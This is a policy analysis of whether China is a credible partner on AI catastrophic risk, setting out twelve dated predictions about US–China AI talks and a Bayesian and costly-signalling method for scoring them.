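# Is China a viable partner on AI risk? The predictions and the record to December 2026

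## What does it mean to call China a viable partner on AI risk?

The partnership view is that China's concern about catastrophic AI risk makes it a workable partner for the United States in reducing that risk. The two countries build the world's most advanced AI systems, and both governments treat the technology as central to a contest for economic and military power. In 2026 their leaders considered whether the two rivals could also cooperate on safety. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Beijing meeting in May, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, which Washington now calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. In September they agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

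### The argument for a shared interest

The argument starts from a technical worry about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Sheehan (2026) observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the leading scientists, in Silicon Valley or Shanghai, do not know how to keep such systems safe as they grow more powerful. Advocates most fear loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. That would endanger everyone, including the country that built the system. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that if racing ahead carries some chance of killing everybody, Americans included, then global limits on AI development might serve the United States better than a race. The same reasoning applies to China.

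Misuse also crosses borders. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a model from either country can help someone do catastrophic harm anywhere, and that neither government can contain this alone. Researchers at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, make a similar case and suggest that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers".

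Chinese leaders and scientists say they also fear losing control of AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July keynote to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gathers earlier remarks, including a 2023 briefing in which China's UN ambassador wanted mankind to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI advocates cooperation, and its memo contains only statements that favour it.

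Scientists took up the subject before politicians did. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major research lab and has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. He and his co-authors concluded that the result would be catastrophic unless people took countermeasures. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) treats that paper as an early sign of concern among influential scientists. Two years later Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that unchecked progress could end in human extinction. Gao and Yao disagree about urgency, though. In 2024 Gao still described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted researchers to shift their effort towards safety at once.

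It is hard to tell how much of the official talk concerns loss of control, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean preventing a runaway system, a hacked server or a chatbot that talks about Taiwan. Alex Colville of the China Media Project found that the standards China's internet regulator released in 2025 in the name of AI safety list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Arcesati has a similar doubt about Xi's speech, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think it is clear that the leadership worries about the same failures as foreign safety researchers.

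Advocates reason that the American and Chinese governments face a common danger and so share an interest on which they can act. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that guard against accidental or rogue nuclear launches. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the success of that sharing partly to earlier contact between the two sides, and reports that a lack of such contact hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan. Sheehan adds that nobody has yet invented an equivalent lock for AI.

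This inference is the weakest part of the argument. Two governments can fear the same disaster and each hope the other will make the sacrifices needed to prevent it, and whichever slows down first may fall behind. Advocates disagree about how much cooperation a shared fear can produce, so the partnership view has three versions, which differ in strength.

### The modest, middle and demanding versions

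The modest version of the view is that China will talk and exchange information. Under Sheehan's 2026 proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, the two would compare ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends regular exchanges of information, without trading concessions. The incident channel is an example of this kind of cooperation. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because the September agreement has no mechanism for verification or enforcement.

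The middle version is that China will adopt safeguards that require it to give something up, if others do the same. For example, Beijing could bar its companies from releasing any open-weight model that gave real help with biological weapons, provided that Washington did the same. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its developer cannot recall it. China would give something up under such a ban. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models as a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The Brookings proposal puts off release restrictions and red lines (capabilities or uses of AI that a party says must never be built or allowed) until trust has been gradually rebuilt. By contrast, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China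 Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development in September.

The demanding version of the claim is that China will accept joint limits that each side can verify. One example would be a treaty that capped the computing power used for any one model and let foreign inspectors into data centres to check. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

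The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 shows why the versions need separate scores. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Bessent's account is right, the summit gives some support to the modest version, because the two leaders discussed a grave risk and reached an understanding, but little to the middle version, because neither army visibly gave anything up.

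The demanding version, in which Beijing would accept a limit with inspections, is still untested. Neither side announced such a limit at the Shenzhen meeting. VOA also quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. As long as that is American policy, the absence of a treaty is very weak evidence of what China would sign.

### Two rival explanations

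The main rival is the bargaining explanation, that Beijing talks about AI safety mainly to gain status, influence over global rules and relief from American export controls on advanced chips. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, fit this explanation well. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted.

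Xi's 2026 keynote fits it too. He asked for AI to remain under human control and, in the same passage, objected to "overstretching the national security concept". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that remark as a repeat of China's standing objections. The day before the keynote, according to DW, 29 nations signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Schaefer regards the organisation as a Chinese bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. China also still has a motive to bargain over chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) noted that two Chinese ministries had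 protested.

Chinese officials need not be lying for any of this to be true. A government can believe in a danger and still demand something in return for its help. The bargaining explanation is harder to apply to the scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the views of three of them, draws mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many of these are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to mislead foreigners. The essay allows for other motives, such as a wish to join a global class of farsighted experts, and one of the three is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products.

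On a second rival account, the growth-first account, the concern is real but ranks below economic growth and catching up with the United States. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan judged in 2024 that China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind as about AI safety. A 2025 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, also fits this account. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the plan aimed to spread AI applications across 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years.

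The ranking may shift with circumstances. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that China has shifted the balance between control and growth in cycles since 2017, depending on how it saw its own technological and economic position. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in the DigiChina forum that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but recently began to take a more active approach as those models neared the frontier. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic".

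### Which Chinese bodies matter

"Beijing" is shorthand for several institutions, some of which compete to lead on AI governance. A warning or promise from one group, such as professors or diplomats, does not commit others, such as ministries or developers.

- The top Party leadership, meaning Xi and the Politburo, sets priorities. In July 2024 a major Party policy document called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with food safety and biosecurity.
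- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main internet regulator and has issued much of the country's binding AI regulation. Companies must file a model with it before they can legally launch the model in China.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China's position abroad. It published the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control.
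- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry and helps to set its technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research. Its expert committee had put human control of AI into a set of ethical norms in 2021, and a vice minister represented China at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in 2023.
- The trade negotiators, under Vice Premier He Lifeng, deal with Bessent. American officials put forward the idea of notifying each other of AI incidents when the two men met in New York in September 2026.

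The two governments therefore discuss AI safety through the same channel as tariffs and chips, which makes it easier for either to trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. Sheehan thinks the United States should leave the dialogue if Chinese officials want only looser chip controls from it.

### Why predictions are a useful test

A speech about keeping AI under human control fits all three accounts. A government might give one because it was frightened of AI, because it wanted a say in international rules, or because it meant to act only after it had caught up. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risks from the 2023 summit, is equally ambiguous. Sheehan pointed out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had long worried about being excluded from international rule-making.

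Conduct over several years is harder to explain away, because it uses up money, time and commercial opportunity. If the partnership view is right, China should build something like an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI for serious risks. Its companies should adopt safety frameworks, which are published rules stating what risks a developer tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model crosses one. These efforts should continue even when Washington offers nothing in return. Under the bargaining explanation, they should rise and fall with the prospect of American concessions, and under the growth-first account, they should stall wherever they slow Chinese developers down. Advocates and sceptics wrote down some of these expectations before the outcome was known, so they have less room to reinterpret events afterwards.

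Conduct can be ambiguous too. In July 2026, media reports suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. That would be the kind of sacrifice we would expect under the middle version, but Arcesati could not tell whether the idea came from worry about dangerous systems or about leaking Chinese know-how.

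## Which predictions did advocates and sceptics make?

Few writers on either side made forecasts in the strict sense. Most described what they had seen in China, named something to watch for, or advised Washington on what to ask for. The twelve predictions below come from texts and interviews published between August 2024 and July 2026. Some authors stated their predictions outright, while others only implied them by describing a pattern that should continue or an indicator that should move if they were right.

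Each prediction also needs a resolution criterion, an observation that settles whether it came true. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the only forecaster to give a deadline. For the other predictions, the cut-off is 4 December 2026, and all or part of the criterion was added for this report. Many of the relevant events had already happened by then, so there was a risk of choosing a test that one side had already passed. To limit that risk, the criteria stay close to the forecasters' own words.

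### Institutions, rules and company promises

In August 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China strengthened its existing institutions for frontier AI safety or created new ones. Several Chinese labs, some with state links, were already testing models, and regulators could write those tests into binding rules. He thought a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be "an even stronger signal". But he did not say that either would happen. The government had announced nothing, and rivalry between agencies that all wanted to lead on AI could prevent a new institute. Sheehan is best read as predicting that such an institute should appear if official concern was turning into policy.

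He made one unconditional forecast, that work on safety "will likely rise in tandem" with China's effort to catch up in AI. Almost any growth in research would satisfy this forecast, so it doesn't count as a test.

In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that its leaders presented as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of taking on domestic work, such as testing models. They judged that the government backed it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. They thought it "could eventually pave the way" for more government machinery to monitor and reduce catastrophic risks, a wording that commits them to very little. They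 also called the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai "an early litmus test" of the network's influence at home, but did not say which result they expected.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the three published in AI Frontiers that autumn, reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The three favour engagement, but their work contains most of the evidence for the prediction that China will create safety bodies without power.

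Their article also proposed a test for companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely followed those made by developers worldwide at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. Singer and his co-authors called compliance with these commitments "a key indicator" of concern about safety in China. They were not optimistic, since none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also did not say how much compliance would be enough, so this report sets the threshold at nine or more of the 17 publishing a safety framework and reporting tests under it.

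The advocates' clearest forecast was about regulation. In September 2025 TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, helped release the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. This non-binding framework covers nearly thirty risks, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared it with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and wrote that China's system was "likely to translate it into binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster".

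They had some evidence for this. Four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee began looking for organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. But more labelling rules would have little bearing on catastrophic risk. Under the added criterion, the prediction counts as true only if a mandatory standard or regulation covers weapons misuse or loss of control, and as partly true if China made only other parts of the framework binding.

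Alex Colville of the China Media Project had already challenged this line of argument in July 2025, naming both Sheehan and Singer. He cited the regulator's 2025 standards, which put political violations first among the risks they list. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had helped draft the standards. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and instead gave assurances that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group.

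Colville concluded that "China's first priority is control for political ends". That is a claim about the present, but it implies that later rules made in the name of AI safety will also put political content first. Sheehan and Singer also wrote that the priority given to content controls was "unlikely to change", so both predictions can come true. Colville did not claim that China would never regulate catastrophic risks, and he called a consensus on safeguards "certainly worth hoping for".

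### What former US officials expected from Beijing

Former Biden administration officials drew mainly on the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a trap. They were also less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was coming, so loss of control seemed "a bit abstract" to them.

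Sullivan supported talks, although he described the Chinese as "inherently skeptical of US risk-reduction proposals" in *China and America must get serious about AI risk* (Mint, January 2026). He recounted that after more than a year of negotiation, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. His remarks imply that Beijing will resist most American proposals at first, and that persistence sometimes works.

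Chinese commentary supports the first half of this. Before the September summit, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

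Most governments would reject one-sided terms, whatever they thought about AI risk. A fair test of Sullivan's view is therefore whether Beijing rejected or ignored most of the American proposals that would have placed the same duties on both countries.

Chris McGuire made a much more pessimistic case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. He estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States, and argued that it feared falling further behind more than it feared terrorists with dangerous models. He also argued that Beijing would see any deal to limit AI capabilities as arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a tool that great powers use to protect their advantages, and think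 that concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Finally, McGuire pointed out that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing only after that crisis, in 1963.

Three of the twelve predictions come from this argument. The first is about motive. McGuire thinks Beijing views safety talks "as an opportunity to increase its access to technology". Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* similarly reports his view that Beijing sees the talks as a way to extract concessions. If he is right, Chinese negotiators should offer safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls, or withhold the measures until the controls are loosened. Complaints about the controls alone would not confirm this, because China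 complains about them in every setting.

McGuire also forecast that China was "extremely unlikely" to agree to measures that meaningfully constrained its ability to catch up. Sheehan, an advocate, likewise wrote in July 2026 that "mutually binding agreements with real teeth" were "probably not possible right now", and two years earlier he had called them "a long shot". They disagree about whether talks are worthwhile without such an agreement. McGuire thinks talks alone will not change Beijing's mind, while Sheehan thinks each country can learn enough from the other to make its own systems safer.

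His third and most specific prediction was that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which he considered sensible, was "likely a class of one", since there was "no other military capability" for which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. This prediction is as much about Washington as about Beijing. It would be wrong if both governments confirmed a limit on AI in some other military use, so Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit matters.

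McGuire also expected that Beijing would come to see negotiation as in its interest if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls and stretched its lead to 18 or 24 months. Nobody can test this prediction until the lead has grown that much. Washington did not act against remote access to chips, one of the loopholes he named, until November 2026.

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, made a milder prediction in September. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he expected China, if the past was any guide, to want little beyond a competitive advantage. But he said that since 2024 a body of Chinese researchers had come to take the risks more seriously, China had developed several capable models of its own and had more confidence as a result, and its leaders had spoken about safety more openly. He thought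 the two countries might still cooperate on a few narrow national security risks. The criterion for McGuire's claim about motive also applies to Center's expectation.

### What advocates expected from the new talks

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic revived interest in official talks by announcing Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws that experts had missed for decades. A week before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that China "might be ready for these discussions". Five days later, Singer argued that "this time could be different", mainly because the recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, had developed its own tests for such risks, and an Anthropic co-founder had said that the results resembled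 his company's.

Singer was recommending a conversation, and by writing "could" he allowed for another failure. His argument still implies a prediction we can check. If the recognition of extreme risks has reached the government, the Chinese delegation, unlike the one at Geneva, should include technical experts and discuss how to test models for those risks. In July MacCarthy and Schonander warned in their Brookings article that the Geneva mismatch "could happen again", citing a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership, to the first meeting.

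In May Singer had wanted a conversation in which both sides agreed that the most extreme risks were real. By September he was more guarded, writing in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) that the two countries "cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks", although he thought they could cooperate anyway. The two statements are compatible, since two governments can agree that extreme risks are real and still rank them differently.

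Bessent said after the Beijing summit that talks could start "within the next four to eight weeks", or by about mid-July. The Chinese government did not confirm the timetable. If the talks started late, the forecast was wrong, but the delay is evidence that Beijing was unwilling only if Beijing caused it.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, had the most ambitious expectation. According to the Brookings article, he thought the dialogue could set up a way to manage crises in which both governments "define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation" and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Triolo described only a possibility, but it belongs among the twelve because it is the only one in which the two governments agree on red lines beyond nuclear weapons.

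Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" proposal is harder to turn into a prediction because it describes what China could sensibly do. If he has read China's interests correctly, the country should keep building institutions and rules even without American concessions, and the predictions about institutions and rules already test that. He also acknowledged that his modest approach "might well prove insufficient".

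Expectations stayed low as the Washington summit approached. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to discuss. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, had set a lower bar in July. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Chu valued talks because they would show Washington where China was going with AI and where it was vulnerable. On her view, talks can be useful even if Beijing never concedes anything, so their usefulness is not evidence that it would.

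### Texts that predict nothing

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* does not forecast what Beijing will sign or build, so it cannot be counted as a failed prediction. It begins by claiming that Beijing has shown itself open to working with others on AI governance since 2017 or earlier, and the rest is a list of statements.

In the July 2026 edition of its memo, MIRI put Xi's Shanghai keynote first and added a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April with two Chinese experts, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan. Zeng said on the panel that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI also dropped a 2024 report in The Economist, listed in the April edition, that Xi had sent his "clearest signal yet" of taking warnings of AI catastrophe seriously. The change improves the evidence by replacing a journalist's reading of Xi with his own words. Both editions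 date the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025, four months too late. The memo is not a prediction, and MIRI never said when or how action would follow the signals. But the memo invites readers to expect cooperation, so it is fair to ask whether action followed.

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. In August 2025 TIME published his article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* It makes an argument about the present, aimed at Americans who use China's supposed indifference as a reason to do nothing. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed shared red lines, risk management frameworks and emergency protocols as ways the two countries could cooperate, but he did not forecast that Beijing would adopt them.

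Chinese advocates who took part in unofficial talks were cautious about how much cooperation was possible. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on those meetings. In it, Xiao Qian wrote that AI safety was one of the few areas where constructive engagement was "still possible". Her colleague Sun Chenghao expected mutual transparency about nuclear and other strategic systems to be "difficult to achieve in the near term", and thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In a separate essay, summarised by Concordia AI, Xiao also called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic".

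Sceptics also made claims about the past. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down AI development, as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Checking that claim requires evidence of what Washington offered and how Beijing replied. Sacks added that nobody could verify Chinese compliance. That objection is about inspection technology and would apply however willing China was to cooperate.

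### The twelve predictions

"Added" marks a criterion, or part of one, that the author did not supply. The cut-off is 4 December 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| No. | Author and date | Wording | Stated or implied | Resolution criterion | Whose criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sheehan, 27 August 2024 | "whether China further empowers, or newly creates, institutions focused on frontier AI safety" | Implied | A state-backed body with a mandate to test frontier models for catastrophic risks is at work | Indicator Sheehan's, threshold added |
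| 2 | Singer and colleagues, 16 June 2025 | CnAISDA "could eventually pave the way for China to build more intragovernmental infrastructure" | Implied | CnAISDA, or a government unit that grew out of it, monitors or tests Chinese models for catastrophic risks | Added |
| 3 | Colville, China Media Project, 30 July 2025 | "China's first priority is control for political ends" | Implied | Political content comes first among the risks in the next binding rules on AI safety | Added |
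| 4 | Singer, Elmgren and Guest, AI Frontiers, autumn 2025 | "whether Chinese developers comply with their commitments" | Implied | At least nine of the 17 signatories publish a safety framework and report tests under it | Indicator the authors', threshold added |
| 5 | Sheehan and Singer, 16 October 2025 | "likely to translate it into binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster" | Stated | China makes rules on weapons misuse or loss of control mandatory before the United States does the same with its own framework; in part, if China makes only other provisions binding | Comparison the authors', choice of risks added |
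| 6 | Sullivan, Los Angeles Times, 11 May 2026 | "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" as a trap | Implied | Beijing rejects or ignores most US proposals that would place the same duties on both countries | Added |
| 7 | McGuire, May 2026 | "an opportunity to increase its access to technology" | Implied | Chinese negotiators make safety measures conditional on looser export controls; in part, if they raise the controls in the talks without setting a condition | Added |
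| 8 | McGuire, May 2026 | "no other military capability where Washington and Beijing would willingly forego the advantages" | Stated | The two governments confirm no limit on AI in any military use except nuclear weapons | Added |
| 9 | Singer, 13 May 2026 | "This time could be different" | Implied | China sends technical experts to the official talks, and they discuss testing for extreme risks | Added |
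| 10 | Bessent, quoted by Concordia AI, May 2026 | "within the next four to eight weeks" | Stated | The first official session takes place by mid-July 2026 | Bessent's |
| 11 | Triolo, quoted by Brookings, by 14 July 2026 | "define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation" | Stated as a possibility | Both governments announce at least one shared red line in these areas | Areas Triolo's, threshold added |
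| 12 | McGuire, May 2026, and Sheehan, 23 July 2026 | "extremely unlikely to agree" (McGuire); "probably not possible right now" (Sheehan) | Stated | China accepts no binding limit on its AI development that others can verify | Added |

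## How much does a correct prediction prove?

A correct prediction about what China will do doesn't prove that the forecaster understood why. Suppose someone predicted in 2024 that Beijing would set up an AI safety institute because it feared losing control of AI, and an institute then appeared. A government that mainly wanted a say in global rules would also have had a reason to set one up, because other countries already had theirs. Since we would expect an institute under either explanation, its creation is little help in deciding which one is right.

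### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how well an event separates two explanations. It is the probability of the event if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick describes the agency's tests of this idea and gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. An event with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind.

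Bayes' rule shows how far to change it. In its odds form, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of an explanation correspond to a probability of 75 per cent, because the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The old odds are what we believed before the event, and people may disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that they can still agree on how strongly each explanation predicts the evidence. An advocate and a sceptic can therefore start with very different odds and still accept that an event should move them both in the same direction.

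### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They compare the partnership view with the bargaining explanation, starting at even odds.

| Event | Probability under the partnership view | Probability under the bargaining explanation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety institute appears | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| No binding pre-release test for loss of control appears | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

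Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by 1.33 and then by 0.56 gives odds of about 0.74, or a probability of about 43 per cent. An advocate who had correctly predicted the institute would end up slightly less confident in the partnership view than at the start.

On the same figures, if no institute had appeared, the ratio would have been 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5, so its absence would have weakened the partnership view more than its appearance strengthened it. This is a mild form of what BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls a hoop test. An explanation must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing does not prove it. A binding test for loss of control would have had a ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5, making it by far the strongest evidence in the example.

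The answer depends heavily on judgement. The 0.5 in the table assumes that a worried Chinese government would have had an even chance of making such a test compulsory by now. Someone could instead put the chance of there being no compulsory test yet at 0.8, arguing that nobody knows how to test reliably for loss of control, so even a worried government would probably still be waiting. That change alone raises the second ratio to 0.89, the final odds to 1.19 and the probability of the partnership view to 54 per cent, making it more likely than its rival instead of less likely.

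The calculation also leaves out the growth-first account. Suppose all three accounts start out equally likely, and the growth-first account gives the institute a probability of 0.5 and the missing test 0.9. The partnership account then falls to about 29 per cent, although its odds against the bargaining account are still 0.74. A probability from a two-way comparison holds only if one of the two accounts is right. The comparison also treats the two as exclusive, but Beijing could be both worried and bargaining, so the comparison has to be about which motive mainly drives its conduct.

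Critics of the method told Zlotnick's colleagues that analysts would never agree on the figures. Defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much without numbers, but less openly. Both points seem right. For real events in China, it is more honest to say which explanation the evidence favours, and whether strongly or weakly, than to report a ratio to two decimal places.

### Why costly acts count for more

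Some acts distinguish well between the explanations because only a sincere government would be likely to take them. Scholars of international relations call these costly signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two types. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, though he noted that the logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

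*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more. Installment costs come later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the government recovers some of them if it keeps its word. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI. It classed licensing requirements and test facilities as sunk costs, and long-term accounting for the chips in data centres as an installment cost.

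Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. For every type except reducible costs, only expensive signals were more convincing than free ones. If governments judge each other the same way, a safety institute with a very small budget will reassure the US government about as much as a speech would.

Much of this research concerns threats. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's types of signal affected how the members judged another country's resolve. China would have to convince a rival that it is willing to cooperate, and Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this is harder than showing resolve. The public tends to punish leaders for looking weak, and seldom for breaking a promise to a rival, so a pledge to Washington ties a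 leader's hands only loosely. A rising power also has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Inaction is ambiguous too, because a rising power that shares the stronger country's goals may leave that country to do the work.

Yoder's most useful point for judging China is that a signal is credible only if sending it would hurt a dishonest sender. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai presumably costs Beijing money, but a government seeking status would gladly pay for it, so the expense is poor evidence that Beijing fears AI. A ban on releasing powerful Chinese open-weight models would be much better evidence, because a government seeking status would lose influence abroad by imposing one.

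Signals also go out of date. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) warned that a country's intentions can change with its officials or its power. Zlotnick made a similar point about Soviet leaders' public assurances in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. He wrote that even an analyst who believed these assurances should not have taken them as a permanent commitment. By the same reasoning, a Chinese speech from 2023 is weaker evidence about Beijing's policy in December 2026 than a recent one.

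### A ranking of the evidence

The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The last column gives a reason a government with little fear of AI might do the same thing.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Other reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Xi's call in July 2026 to forestall loss of control | It is free and wins goodwill abroad |
| Non-binding document | The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Developers can ignore it |
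| Institution | CnAISDA | It gives China a place in international discussions |
| Budget and staff | Salaried researchers with the computing power to test frontier models | The same staff can help domestic industry |
| Binding rule | A test for loss of control that developers must pass before release | Officials may not enforce it |
| Foregone advantage | A ban on open-weight models that help with biological weapons | It may keep know-how from foreigners |

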